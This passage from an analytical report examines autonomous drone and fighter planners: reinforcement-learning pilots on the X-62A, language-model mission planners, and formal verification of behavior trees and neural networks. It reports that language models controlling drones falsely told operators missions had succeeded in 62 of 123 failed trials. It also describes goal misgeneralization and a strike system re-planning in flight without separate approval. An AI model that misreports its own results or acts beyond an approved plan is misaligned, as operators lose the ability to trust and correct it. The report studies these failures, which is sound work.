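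In the behavior tree, the recall was one line near the top, so it took priority however many cells were still unsearched. Engineers can get the same priority in a learned system by handling the recall in ordinary code outside the network instead of including it in the reward.

### Reinforcement learning on the X-62A

Learned policies have already flown a fighter jet. The work began in simulation with DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, which Heron Systems won. Cushman's *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward* reports that Heron's software beat seven other companies' programs and an experienced F-16 pilot. The runner-up had a design much like the Swiss system's, with a higher level that switched among specialist policies. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that the runner-up won all five of its fights against a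 graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

The flights took place on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 rebuilt so that software can fly it. In December 2022, programs from four developers flew it against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board (DARPA, 2023). The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in 2023, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

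In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI describes its part in these tests. The company's programs fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents. Before flying, they had to destroy the opponent in more than 90% of the fights they started from an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those they started on the defensive. Engineers also set limits for breaking off a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet.

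These flights are strong evidence that a learned policy can maneuver a real jet, but much weaker evidence about group planners, because one aircraft fighting one opponent has no tasks to divide. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, also notes that the X-62A program did not include real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

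The Air Force has since closed part of that gap. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). The Air Force's own account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler), does not describe how the developers trained these agents, so it is unclear whether they are learned policies. By July 2026, an AI agent was also flying an F-16 from the standard fleet, with a switch that returns control to the pilot. DARPA (2026) plans to move on to several aircraft fighting beyond visual range, and its program manager said many hard questions remained about the trustworthiness of combat AI.

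### What Shield AI documents about Hivemind

Shield AI, which later bought Heron Systems, sells Hivemind, software that has flown groups of aircraft. If learned policies are now used for group planning as well as one-on-one dogfights, Hivemind is likely to be one of the systems that use them.

Shield AI's technical statements describe Hivemind as a program made of many modules. *Delivering Hivemind* (Burtness, 2023) describes tested software modules that use AI "in key areas". Perception modules estimate where the aircraft is and what surrounds it, and planning components use those estimates to choose the next action. The company's *Hivemind Enterprise* product page lists task planning, behavior planning, motion planning and multi-agent teaming as separate functions. In *The Hivemind Working Toward Resilient Intelligent Teams*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, an interviewer asked Nathan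 Michael, the company's technology chief, whether machine learning and reinforcement learning explained why adapting Hivemind to a new aircraft had become so much faster. He mainly credited reusable software and testing tools.

Group flight as Shield AI describes it works more like ordinary planning code. In July 2024, Hivemind flew two Firejet target drones in formation. The Firejet installment of Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025) attributes their coordination to geometry and does not mention reinforcement learning. When one drone got slightly ahead, it flew a longer path so that the other could catch up, and both stayed within preset mission and safety limits. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* describes later team flights in which a Hornet drone received a new target location from another aircraft and replanned its route to get there, which conventional route-planning software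 can also do. The decision to attack stayed with the operator.

Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, describes a larger role for learning in Hivemind than Shield AI does. It says that Hivemind uses reinforcement learning to discover and carry out "winning strategies", alongside algorithms for planning, mapping and state estimation. Shield AI says that it used reinforcement learning "where appropriate" on the X-62A, and it listed coordination among several aircraft as a future use of the methods it developed there.

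The flights have since become more ambitious. Shield AI (2026) announced a test in which Hivemind flew two Navy BQM-177A target jets together. ASDNews reported that the jets defended patrol positions against simulated attackers. The company says Hivemind also flew several of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft in formation, and *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) dates that flight to October 26, 2026. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the aircraft also carried out tactics against opponents beyond visual range. A formation flight does not show which parts of the software were learned. The company's documents place reinforcement learning in the dogfighting agent and describe planning modules around the rest, so they do not establish that a learned policy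 divides tasks among the aircraft.

Ordinary code can also run alongside a learned pilot as a safeguard. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of one such safeguard on the X-62A, though with a human pilot at the controls.

### From simulation to flight

A learned policy adapts to its simulator, including the simulator's mistakes. In the Swiss system, an aircraft in an opponent's line of fire has an 80% chance of being destroyed in each simulation step of a hundredth of a second. After three steps the chance is 99.2%. The line of fire extends 3.5 km, which a real cannon shell, at roughly 1,000 meters per second, would take more than three seconds to cover. A policy can therefore win in this simulator by pointing its aircraft at a distant target for an instant, which would achieve very little in real flight.

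The X-62A flights revealed gaps of this kind. After the first flights, DARPA's program manager said there had been some differences from the simulated results, DefenseScoop reported. Shield AI says that simulation and flight do not match one-to-one. In early flights, its program closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to the distance from the target, and engineers added it as a constraint in training. The company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. The fix depended on experienced pilots who could recognize and explain the problem, and on a rule that people had worked out by hand.

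Drone groups are subject to errors that a single jet doesn't face. If position reports in the search mission arrive two seconds late, a drone flying at 15 meters per second is 30 meters from its reported position. Late messages can also lead two drones to claim the same cell, and if messages in the simulator always arrived instantly, the policies weren't trained to resolve that conflict. Trainers can vary the delays, wind and sensor errors in simulation, but they have to choose what to vary and by how much, so they have to anticipate events much as the author of a behavior tree does.

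More flight testing helps only up to a point. Shield AI's *From Concept to Combat* (2024) acknowledges that extensive and costly flight tests fail to prove performance in all relevant environments. Pass marks such as a 90% kill rate measure skill, so they could miss goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays skillful but pursues the wrong goal. Group flights are especially expensive to supervise. The Federal Aviation Administration required a crewed chase plane for each of the two Firejets, and at that ratio a test of the search mission would need six chase planes.

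## Language models as mission planners

A language-model planner can take on a new kind of mission without new rules or training if engineers have already connected it to the drones.

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. To let it direct drones, engineers use the prompt to list the available actions, such as taking off or flying to a point, and specify how the model must request them. Ordinary code reads each request, known as a tool call, and carries it out. Some designs use the model only before launch, while others let it keep redirecting the group until the mission ends.

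### Translating an order into a behavior tree

The most limited job for the model is to write the script. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) describes a system that turns a spoken or typed command into a behavior tree for a robot swarm. Software translates the command into English, and a classifier rejects it if it looks unsafe. The language model then receives the command with a full list of permitted actions and conditions and writes a tree in a structured text format, after which it has no further part in the mission. A parser, fixed code that checks the text's structure, accepts the tree only if it is complete and every leaf is on the list.

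No person approves the tree, although Majeed and Majid recommend operator approval for sensitive tasks in the real world.

The researchers tested 11 open models with between 6.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They then trained one of the best, Falcon3, on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees, and compared it with the original on 50 new commands. With no example tree in the prompt, the parser accepted none of the original model's trees and 72% of the retrained model's. With two examples, it accepted 94% and 98%, respectively. Typical errors were broken formatting, missing parts and actions that were not on the list. Translation took about 4 seconds for a spoken command and 5.5 seconds for a typed one, a delay that matters little before launch.

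These percentages measure whether a tree is well formed, but a well-formed tree can still be wrong for the mission. Majeed and Majid also measured how closely the wording of each tree matched a reference tree, and they left scoring by mission success to later work.

Suppose a commander tells such a system to "find the jammer and keep us connected", and the permitted list contains every condition and action from the search mission's tree. The model might put the relay line above the search line, as the hand-written tree does, so that one drone relays while five search. It might also put the search line first, because the commander mentioned the jammer first. Every drone would then take a search cell, and the relay post would stay empty until no cells were free. The parser would accept both trees, because they differ only in the order of their permitted parts.

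The order also leaves out the boundary, the 20% battery limit and the recall. The model may omit them too unless engineers have written them into the prompt as standing rules, and the parser does not check for them. "Us" could mean the drones and the commander at the launch point, or only the drones. An officer could catch these problems before launch, but only by reading the tree as closely as a programmer would.

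### One plan carried out by fixed code

In *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026), the model writes a plan for the current situation, whereas a tree contains standing rules for situations that may arise. The system flies a single simulated drone. The prompt contains the user's request, the available tools, the mission rules, the drone's condition and the objects its camera has detected. In one call, the model returns a short explanation and an ordered list of tool calls. For a request to take off to 5 meters and move forward 3 meters, the list is takeoff(5), forward(3).

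Fixed code then carries out the listed steps in order, and a separate safety validator checks every movement. The code calls the model again only if a step fails, and only a limited number of times. No person approves the plan, but a log records the model's explanation, the plan and the result of each step, so an investigator can reconstruct what happened.

Such a list reacts less than a behavior tree. In the search mission, a list written at launch would send drone 4 to its next cell even after drone 2 had found the jammer, because no step had failed. Uysal and colleagues acknowledge that if an object moves or an obstacle appears after the model has planned, their system responds only when a tool call fails.

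The experiment tested 108 requests in eight categories, including takeoff and landing, missions with several steps, and deliberate safety violations. Plans were most reliable when the request gave exact numbers, which the model could copy into a tool call. Object searches depended on the camera software, and in longer missions an unnoticed failure in one step could ruin the later ones. The experiment gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur.

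### Choosing each action from feedback

A planner can react sooner if the model makes a new decision after every action. *AerialClaw* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software for single drones that works this way. At each step, the prompt contains the mission, the available skills, a summary of what the sensors have detected, and the history so far. The model returns one skill and its settings, such as a flight to a particular point. Fixed code checks the request against a list of permitted skills and a geofence (a virtual boundary), and requires a person's approval for critical commands. The result of the action goes into the next prompt.

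The code for the skills and the checks stays fixed, but the planner's instructions can change between missions. After each mission, the software writes a summary of lessons, which it can retrieve for similar tasks or turn into new strategy documents. The planner may therefore behave differently from one week to the next even if nobody has changed the model or the code. Li and colleagues demonstrated the system in simulation, on tasks such as patrolling several points and reporting what was there, but they give no success rates or delays.

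In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar loop with ten simulated drones. One central model looks up which drones and sensors exist, reads their positions and batteries, and sends commands. Fixed code rejects badly formed commands, such as a takeoff to an altitude of zero. If the model tries to finish while a drone is still flying, the software adds a reminder to the prompt. The reminder offers less protection than code that rejects a command, because the model still has to interpret it. Nobody approves the model's decisions. Iannoli explains in his master's thesis, *Autonomous Control of Drone Swarms Using AI Agents*, that the user writes the first request and does not supervise the full execution.

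Six models attempted each mission ten times. In the coverage mission, the drones had to spread out over a 400 m by 300 m rectangle, using a tool that calculated their positions. In the formation mission, they had to form a star, and the researchers assigned them distant places so that their flight paths were likely to cross. In the irrigation mission, they had to collect readings from four ground sensors and turn on the water if average humidity was 57% or lower or the temperature was 30°C or higher. A run succeeded only if every drone that took off had landed and shut down by the end.

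| Model | Coverage | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 50% |

Two lighter models did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 never completed the formation or irrigation missions, and Qwen3 8B completed the formation mission in 20% of runs and the irrigation mission in none. Each figure is based on ten runs, so a difference of 10 percentage points is only one run, and the kinds of error matter more than the ranking.

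Many failures came at the end of a mission. In the coverage mission, GPT-5.2 often brought the drones to the right positions but then failed to land them all or shut them down. Other failures were errors in simple reasoning. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected every sensor reading in 90% of the irrigation runs but made the correct decision in only 40%, although one line of ordinary code could have applied the decision rule correctly every time. GPT-5.2 tended to water unnecessarily, while DeepSeek V3.2 tended to skip watering that was needed.

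Iannoli and colleagues also removed the positioning tool from the coverage mission. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 20% to 100%, and they attribute its earlier failures to trouble using the tool. However, they also relaxed the test, counting a run without the tool as a success if at least one drone took off and landed inside the rectangle without any collision. The two figures are therefore not comparable. GLM 4.7's results are better evidence that the tool helps, because its success rate fell from 100% to 70% without it, even though the test was easier.

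### The search mission, one decision at a time

Suppose the commander gives "find the jammer and keep us connected" to a planner of this kind. The model starts by sending drone 1 to the relay post and the other five to nearby cells. Some minutes later, drone 5 detects the jammer's signal in the northeast corner, where the jamming is strong enough to cut its link to the relay. The model now has to choose the next action, and the order supports at least three:

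- Send drone 5 into the corner without contact, and wait for it to return with the jammer's position.
- Hold drone 5 at the edge of radio range and report only a direction, treating that as having found the jammer.
- Move drone 1 toward the corner, which keeps drone 5 connected but may cut both drones off from the commander.

In the hand-written tree, an engineer decided this before launch. Drone 5 searches its cell whether or not it has a link, and drone 1 stays at its post. Here the model decides in flight, and because its output is sampled, it may decide differently next time. AerialClaw can pause for human input, but only on commands its developers have marked as critical, which might not include moving a relay drone.

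The relay also needs a replacement before its battery reaches 20%. The tree has a written step for this, but the looping model has to detect the falling battery, choose a replacement and send it early enough to avoid a gap in relay coverage, while managing five searchers.

A long mission contains many such decisions. If each were right 99% of the time and no mistake could be repaired, a mission with 100 decisions would go entirely right only about 37% of the time. Real systems do better when the model receives an error message and can try something else.

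### Delays and false reports

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, give the most detailed figures on such errors. They gave language models control of single drones through a common interface and judged the outcome from flight data instead of the models' own reports. In simulation with one of two common types of autopilot software, eight of the eleven main models completed at least 90% of six basic missions. A script with no language model passed all eight missions it could run.

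Across all the experiments, 123 of 1,037 scored trials failed. In 62 of those failures, the model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded. Ordinary software was partly to blame, because in 30 of the 62 cases the model was repeating a false success message from the interface. But the models also missed plain contradictions. One message reported that the mission was complete but gave the drone's position as 1,209 m from the launch point, where it should have been.

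In the most common failure, which occurred in 20 trials, the planner sent a movement command and then continued as though the drone had arrived, although the interface had only confirmed that it accepted the command. All 20 trials ended with a false report of success. In the search mission, the same mistake could lead a planner to cross a cell off the list while its drone was still on the way. If the jammer was in that cell, the group would go on to search all the other cells.

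Models recovered more often when errors were visible to them. In ordinary missions where the interface rejected a command or a command failed, 46 of 67 trials still succeeded with one type of autopilot and 39 of 74 with the other.

Keeping time was harder. Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to hold a simulated drone in the air for about ten seconds. The holds lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 of 110 were within two seconds of the requested time. The models had no clock, so they could let time pass only by making more tool calls. If the commander allows the relay post to be empty for at most thirty seconds, code has to time the gap.

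The eleven main models, which ran in their providers' data centers, had median decision times of 0.65 to 3.05 seconds. A drone flying at 15 meters per second covers about 10 to 46 m in that time. This is fast enough for assigning cells that take two minutes to search, but too slow for avoiding a collision. Small models running on a laptop had medians of 14.5 to 35.3 seconds, and with the slowest of them, a drone would cross an entire 500 m cell before the next decision. The difference matters because jamming can cut a group's link to a data center, and the group then has to rely on whatever model it carries.

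The long missions suggest leaving progress tracking to fixed code, which did it more reliably than a model that had to reconstruct its progress from a growing conversation. When models supervised a survey flight of more than ten minutes, three of nine trials passed. In a separate trial of the same mission, Ramos Silva and Burke stored the flight plan in ordinary server software and shut down the controlling program halfway through, and the drone still finished the survey.

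They also flew real quadcopters in netted cages, where 25 of 27 trials passed. The prompts correctly described the aircraft as simulated or real. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped a health check before takeoff in simulation but added it when the prompt said the aircraft was real. This is a single case, and the change was an improvement, but it means a model may not behave on a real mission exactly as it did in simulated trials.

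### A language model on every drone

A central model is a single point of failure, like the central bidding program in DARPA's swarm experiments. In *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms*, Iannoli, Trotta and colleagues (2026) removed the central model by giving each of ten simulated drones its own small language model. In a search and rescue mission, the drones had to count 5, 10 or 20 moving survivors. Each drone's software turned the results of its actions into short notes, and drones passed notes to their neighbors.

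Whether missions finished depended largely on how the drones forwarded notes. When drones forwarded everything, they completed 70% to 85% of runs. When the language model decided what to forward, they completed none. When fixed code checked each note against what the neighbor probably already knew and sent only new information, they completed every run. The fixed code also cut the data sent per mission from 6–7 megabytes to less than half a megabyte, which would help a group under jamming. As with the irrigation rule, the models did better when code took over a routine decision.

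Each model can work with only a limited amount of text, so the software also has to choose what to keep in the prompt. It always includes the original mission, but it stores later notes in queues and deletes the oldest when a queue is full. In the search mission, a recall order would arrive after launch, so if the software treated it as an ordinary note, it could delete the order from a drone's prompt while the drone was still searching. Designers would have to store such orders permanently or handle them in code outside the model.

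### Scout AI's Fury

A military system can combine a large central model with smaller ones on the vehicles. Scout AI, a US defense startup, demonstrated this in central California with its Fury software, which directed a ground vehicle and several drones. According to TechSpot, a model with more than 100 billion parameters received the order, planned the mission and assigned parts of it to models on the vehicles with around 10 billion parameters each. The system then located a truck and destroyed it with an explosive drone.

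According to Scout AI's (2026) announcement of February 18, the commander states an objective, and Fury writes a plan and submits it to the commander for approval before acting. Fury then gives each vehicle its task in ordinary language, monitors video and position data, and adjusts the plan as the situation changes. It reads each vehicle's technical documentation and writes instructions in the format the vehicle accepts. The vehicles' own flight and driving software stays unchanged. New Atlas reported that the system senses its surroundings mainly with simple cameras instead of radar or laser sensors.

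The commander's approval covers Fury's original plan. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the other systems and arranged the next actions by itself, while an operator supervised. Scout AI's announcement does not specify whether a revised plan goes back to the commander or whether someone must approve the strike separately. In the search mission, a commander could approve a plan that keeps drone 1 as the relay, and Fury could later reassign drone 1 to the search.

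Delegating in ordinary language creates a second point at which instructions are open to interpretation. The large model might tell drone 1 to "hold position and maintain the link", and the smaller model on board would then have to decide whether that still applies at 20% battery. A filmed demonstration on real vehicles is evidence that the design can work, but Scout AI has not published how many attempts it made, how often they failed or how long the decisions took.

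Anduril, another US defense company, demonstrated voice control of four jet drones in Texas in September 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* reports that one technician directed the flight with a few spoken phrases and keyboard commands. The drones formed a patrol, and one of them fired a simulated missile at an approaching enemy. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* identifies the target as a simulated Chinese J-35 fighter.

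The magazine's account mentions software that converts speech to text and back, but no large language model that chooses tasks. Before takeoff, mission planners could set a patrol boundary, select prebuilt behaviors and require the drones to ask permission before engaging. The technician's phrases then triggered those behaviors, but the reporter noted that it was impossible to know how much of the flight Anduril had programmed in advance. The software requested permission twice, first to intercept the simulated enemy and then to engage it, so the technician approved the attack just before it happened, not only during planning.

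## What can be proved about each kind of planner

To prove something about a planner, an engineer needs a mathematical model of the planner and its surroundings, and a specification precise enough for a computer to check. Both are easier to write for a script than for a neural network, but even a proof about a script applies only to the model and the properties in the specification.

### Model checking and temporal logic

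A model checker is a program that starts from a model's initial states, computes every state that can follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. If the model can violate the specification, the program prints a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that leads to the violation. The search is certain to end only if the number of states is finite, so engineers represent quantities such as position and battery charge with a finite set of values.

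They write the specification in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G p means that p is true at every moment of a run, and F p means that p is true now or at some later moment. Two requirements of the search mission then look like this:

- G(battery ≤ 20% → returning): a drone at or below 20% is never doing anything except flying home.
- G(recall → F landed): whenever a recall arrives, the drone eventually lands at the launch point.

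The search mission's behavior tree violates both. A drone with 20% battery that is 40 m from the boundary turns inward instead of flying home, because line 1 has priority. An engineer might decide that the tree is right in this case and add an exception to the specification. The second violation is a real fault, because a recalled drone goes back and forth near a launch point close to the boundary, just as a drone with a low battery does.

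A model checker can disprove a "never" property by finding a run with one moment that violates it. To disprove that a drone "eventually" lands, it has to find a run that can continue forever without a landing, because after any finite flight the drone might still land. The "eventually" operator, F, also sets no deadline, so a commander who wants every drone home within five minutes needs a specification that includes a clock.

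Computation tree logic (CTL) distinguishes what happens in every possible future from what happens in at least one. Serbinowska and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that picks a direction arbitrarily at each tick. The drone is not guaranteed to reach its goal, since it may fly north and south forever, but from every state at least one future leads there. A seller who promises that drones "can always get home" may mean only that such a future always exists.

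### What BehaVerify can check

BehaVerify, from Vanderbilt University, applies model checking to behavior trees. The user writes the tree, its environment and the specifications in one file, which BehaVerify translates for nuXmv, an existing model checker. BehaVerify treats a whole tick as one step, whereas a simple translation would count every visit to a node as a separate step. This is valid if the environment changes only between ticks, which BehaVerify assumes.

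Serbinowska and colleagues tested the tool on artificial trees with 11 to 2,055 nodes. For the largest tree, nuXmv took about 2 seconds to check a CTL specification and 154 seconds to check an LTL one. With the node-by-node translation, the CTL check exceeded the five-minute limit at 519 nodes. The first version of the tool, which they presented in 2022, had handled a model of just over 100 nodes.

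However, node counts are a poor measure of how hard a tree is to verify. The tree with 2,055 nodes had only 8,200 possible states, because its memory held little more than one counter. A realistic drone tree with more than 30 nodes had about 7.5 million reachable states, because its model included position, height and battery. Checking that the drone stayed within its height limits took 87 seconds. Serbinowska and colleagues then rewrote the tree without nodes that remember a running child. This cut the reachable states to about 95,000 and the checking time to half a second, so the way people write a script affects how easily they can verify it.

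The drone tree came from *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025), which presents a competing tool, BT2Fiacre. On the same height check, BT2Fiacre ran for more than five minutes. In Ingrand's own work, it ran for 1 hour and 16 minutes on a server to list all 49 million states. Unlike BehaVerify, BT2Fiacre can handle durations and truly parallel nodes. Another competitor, MoVe4BT, does not accept specifications about variables such as the battery level.

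### The battery fault

Ingrand's tree, described earlier, could miss a critically low battery. One sequence measures the battery and lands the drone if the charge is critical. If the charge is low but not critical, a later child of the sequence sends the drone to a charging station. That flight takes many ticks, and the sequence has memory, so each tick resumes at the flight and skips the measurement. If the charge becomes critical during the flight, the landing action receives no tick and the drone keeps flying.

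Ingrand proved that a critical battery charge leads to an attempt to land within two ticks. His formula applied only at moments when the tree had just measured the battery. The proof was correct, but it did not cover the flight to the charging station.

Serbinowska and colleagues wrote a stricter rule for their recreation of the tree, requiring the landing action to be active on every tick with a critical battery, and the model checker found a counterexample. They note that Ingrand's tool could have expressed the same rule, but they think they found the fault because specifications were easy to write and quick to check, so they checked more of them. Without this rule, the tree would have passed every other check even though it could let the drone keep flying when it should have landed.

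### A neural network inside a behavior tree

BehaVerify also accepts behavior trees in which a neural network makes some of the decisions. Serbinowska and colleagues tested this with one simulated drone on a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network replaced a standard route-finding algorithm. It took the positions of the drone and its goal as four whole numbers, each with ten possible values, and output either a step in one of four directions or no move.

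Four such numbers have 10,000 possible combinations. BehaVerify ran the network on every one and stored the chosen actions in a table. The model checker then used the table instead of analyzing the network's 1,000 neurons. Because the table covers every possible input, the result is exact for that network.

The researchers trained two networks, one with 100% accuracy on the training data and one with 99.95%. They checked whether the drone never enters an obstacle, and whether it always eventually reaches its goal unless the goal lies on an obstacle. Both networks passed the obstacle check in under a second, but only the one with 100% accuracy passed the goal check. The other could bring the drone to a position where it chose an action that made no progress. Because the position and goal stayed the same, the network kept choosing that action at every tick, and the drone stayed there forever.

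If the training data covered the whole table, 99.95% accuracy would mean five wrong rows. A tester who tried 100 random inputs would miss all five about 95% of the time, and so could easily approve a network that can strand a drone.

The table grows very quickly when one network receives the positions and goals of several drones:

| Drones | Input numbers | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10⁴ (10,000) |
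| 2 | 8 | 10⁸ (100 million) |
| 5 | 20 | 10²⁰ (100 billion billion) |

Filling the table at a million rows a second would take 100 seconds for two drones and about three million years for five. If each drone ran its own network and received only its own position and goal, one table of 10,000 rows would be enough for all of them. But the model checker would still have to consider every combination of the five drones' positions and goals, which is again 10²⁰. The search mission also needs a record of which of its 36 cells the drones have searched, and that record alone has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible values.

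### What verifiers can show for larger networks

When a table is too large, engineers can use a neural-network verifier, which checks whole ranges of inputs at once. Suppose a tiny policy scores "search" as 3x and "return" as 2x + 0.5, where x is the battery charge as a fraction, and picks the action with the higher score. The verifier has to prove that "return" scores higher for every x from 0 to 0.2. Over that range, the search score lies between 0 and 0.6 and the return score between 0.5 and 0.9. Because these ranges overlap, they don't by themselves prove that "return" always scores higher.

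The verifier therefore splits the inputs at 0.1. In the lower half, the search score is at most 0.3 and the return score is at least 0.5. In the upper half, the search score is at most 0.6 and the return score is at least 0.7. The return score is higher in both halves, which proves the property for every charge in the range, including untested values.

Real networks are harder to verify because a typical neuron outputs zero below a threshold and a rising value above it. The verifier may have to consider both cases for each neuron, and 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Good methods avoid most of this work, but in the worst case it still grows exponentially with the number of neurons (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*).

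An annual competition tracks the tools' progress. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its benchmarks. The networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu have 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters each. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the 2026 rules allowed each tool 116 seconds per property. In a benchmark closer to drone control, the tools check whether a controller with 275 parameters keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but the properties to be proved concern only small changes to the pixels of single images.

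*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) shows the same range of sizes a year earlier. The winning tool left 2,994 of 60,000 checks on image networks undecided after 1,000 seconds each. New tools are becoming quicker to build, though. Two researchers built the second-placed tool of 2026 in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

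Many learned policies are small enough for such tools. Hobbs and colleagues describe networks with up to six layers of 512 nodes as typical. A network of that size has about 1.3 million connections, and the competition includes bigger ones. The greater obstacle is checking a whole sequence of decisions. According to Marzari and colleagues, the most mature methods check a single decision, such as whether a policy could choose to fly forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. A mission consists of many decisions in a row, and each action changes the next observation.

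The verifier also needs a model of the aircraft and its surroundings to cover a whole mission. The verifier computes a range that is certain to contain the drone's true position, and this range tends to widen with each step. If the range widened by 1 m every second, the position would be uncertain by 600 m after ten minutes, which is more than the width of a search cell. The proof would then fail even if the real drone always stayed inside the boundary.

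Marzari and colleagues list groups of learned policies and policies that remember earlier observations as open problems. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the size of the group. The central question for a planner is when proofs about each drone can be combined into a proof about the team, and researchers don't yet know the answer.

Engineers can settle for results weaker than proof. In one comparison in the survey, an exact method took 1 hour and 46 minutes to map every input that led a collision-avoidance network to an unsafe action. A sampling method mapped about 90% of that region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Engineers can also test whole flights in simulation. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that this scales better than proof but depends heavily on which conditions the testers sample.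 If 3,000 independent random flights all succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such flights would fail. That figure does not apply if the enemy jams the radio in a way the simulation did not include.

### Language models and the plans they write

No comparable proof exists for a language model's choice of plan. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, appear in the verification competition only in small networks that work with images. One benchmark uses two transformers cut down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Two others include transformers in networks of up to 68 million parameters, but these take only four or five numbers as input. The smallest model that Majeed and Majid tested for writing behavior trees has 6.7 billion parameters, almost 100 times as many as the largest of these networks. A table of every possible input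 would not help either, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words.

Even with faster computers, someone would still have to specify which plans are wrong for which orders. The 20% battery rule fits in one line of logic, but nobody has a formula for a sensible reading of "find the jammer and keep us connected". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports problems with both scale and specification. It recommends treating large models as assistants and checking their outputs independently wherever engineers can state formally what a correct output is.

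Once a language model has written a behavior tree, a model checker can examine it like any other. In the earlier example, a language model could put either the relay line or the search line first, and a parser would accept both trees. Suppose the commander's staff have a standing specification that the relay post must never stay unclaimed for more than thirty seconds while drones are searching. A model checker would reject the tree with the search line first and print a run in which all six drones claim search cells.

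Proving that a plan meets its specification is useful only if the specification is right. If a language model also translates the order into the specification, it can misread the order in the same way in both the plan and the specification, and the proof will still succeed. Zheng and colleagues therefore want engineers to check generated specifications too. A planner that chooses each action in flight never produces a complete plan, so engineers must rely on run-time checks of individual actions.

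### How far proofs about scripts reach

Scripting a planner does not guarantee that it can be verified. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues, 2024) shows that a behavior tree can carry out any computation if its memory can hold whole numbers of any size. No algorithm can therefore decide for every such tree whether it ever reaches a given state. If every variable has a fixed range, the tree is equivalent to a finite state machine, and a model checker can in principle search all of its states. An engineer has to set these ranges, but most mission logic can work within them. For example, a counter of searched cells never needs to go beyond 36.

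The model of the world may also be wrong. BehaVerify assumes that nothing outside the tree changes during a tick, and its drone examples place the aircraft on a grid of whole numbers. The user can include wind as an arbitrary push between ticks but has to set its maximum strength, and the proof covers only gusts up to that limit. If the model allows a push of any strength in any direction at every tick, no tree can pass, however well written. Ingrand notes that a model checker with no information about the surroundings has to consider every outcome of every action, although the real world is usually more constrained.

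Learned policies have the same weakness. In the quadrotor benchmark, the model of the aircraft's motion is a small neural network trained to approximate a real quadrotor in two dimensions, so a proof about the controller depends on how accurate that approximation is.

Groups of drones are the hardest to verify. Ingrand says that several trees running together would probably be intractable for his tool, because each possible order of their steps creates more states. His search covered roughly 10,800 states a second. At that rate, checking the 3,600 combinations of cell and battery level used earlier would take less than a second for one drone, 20 minutes for two, 50 days for three and about six billion years for six. Some model checkers, including nuXmv, can process large sets of states at once and do much better on regular problems. Engineers can also treat the six identical drones as interchangeable,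 but this reduces the number of states by a factor of at most 720.

Checking each drone separately avoids the growth but can miss failures of the group. Suppose the relay drone's battery reaches 20%, so it releases the post and flies home, and another drone claims the post at once. If that second drone is 3 km away and flies at 15 meters per second, no drone is at the post for 200 seconds. Both drones have met their individual specifications, but the group has broken the commander's second requirement. Drones that launch together may also reach 20% at about the same time, leaving none to take over.

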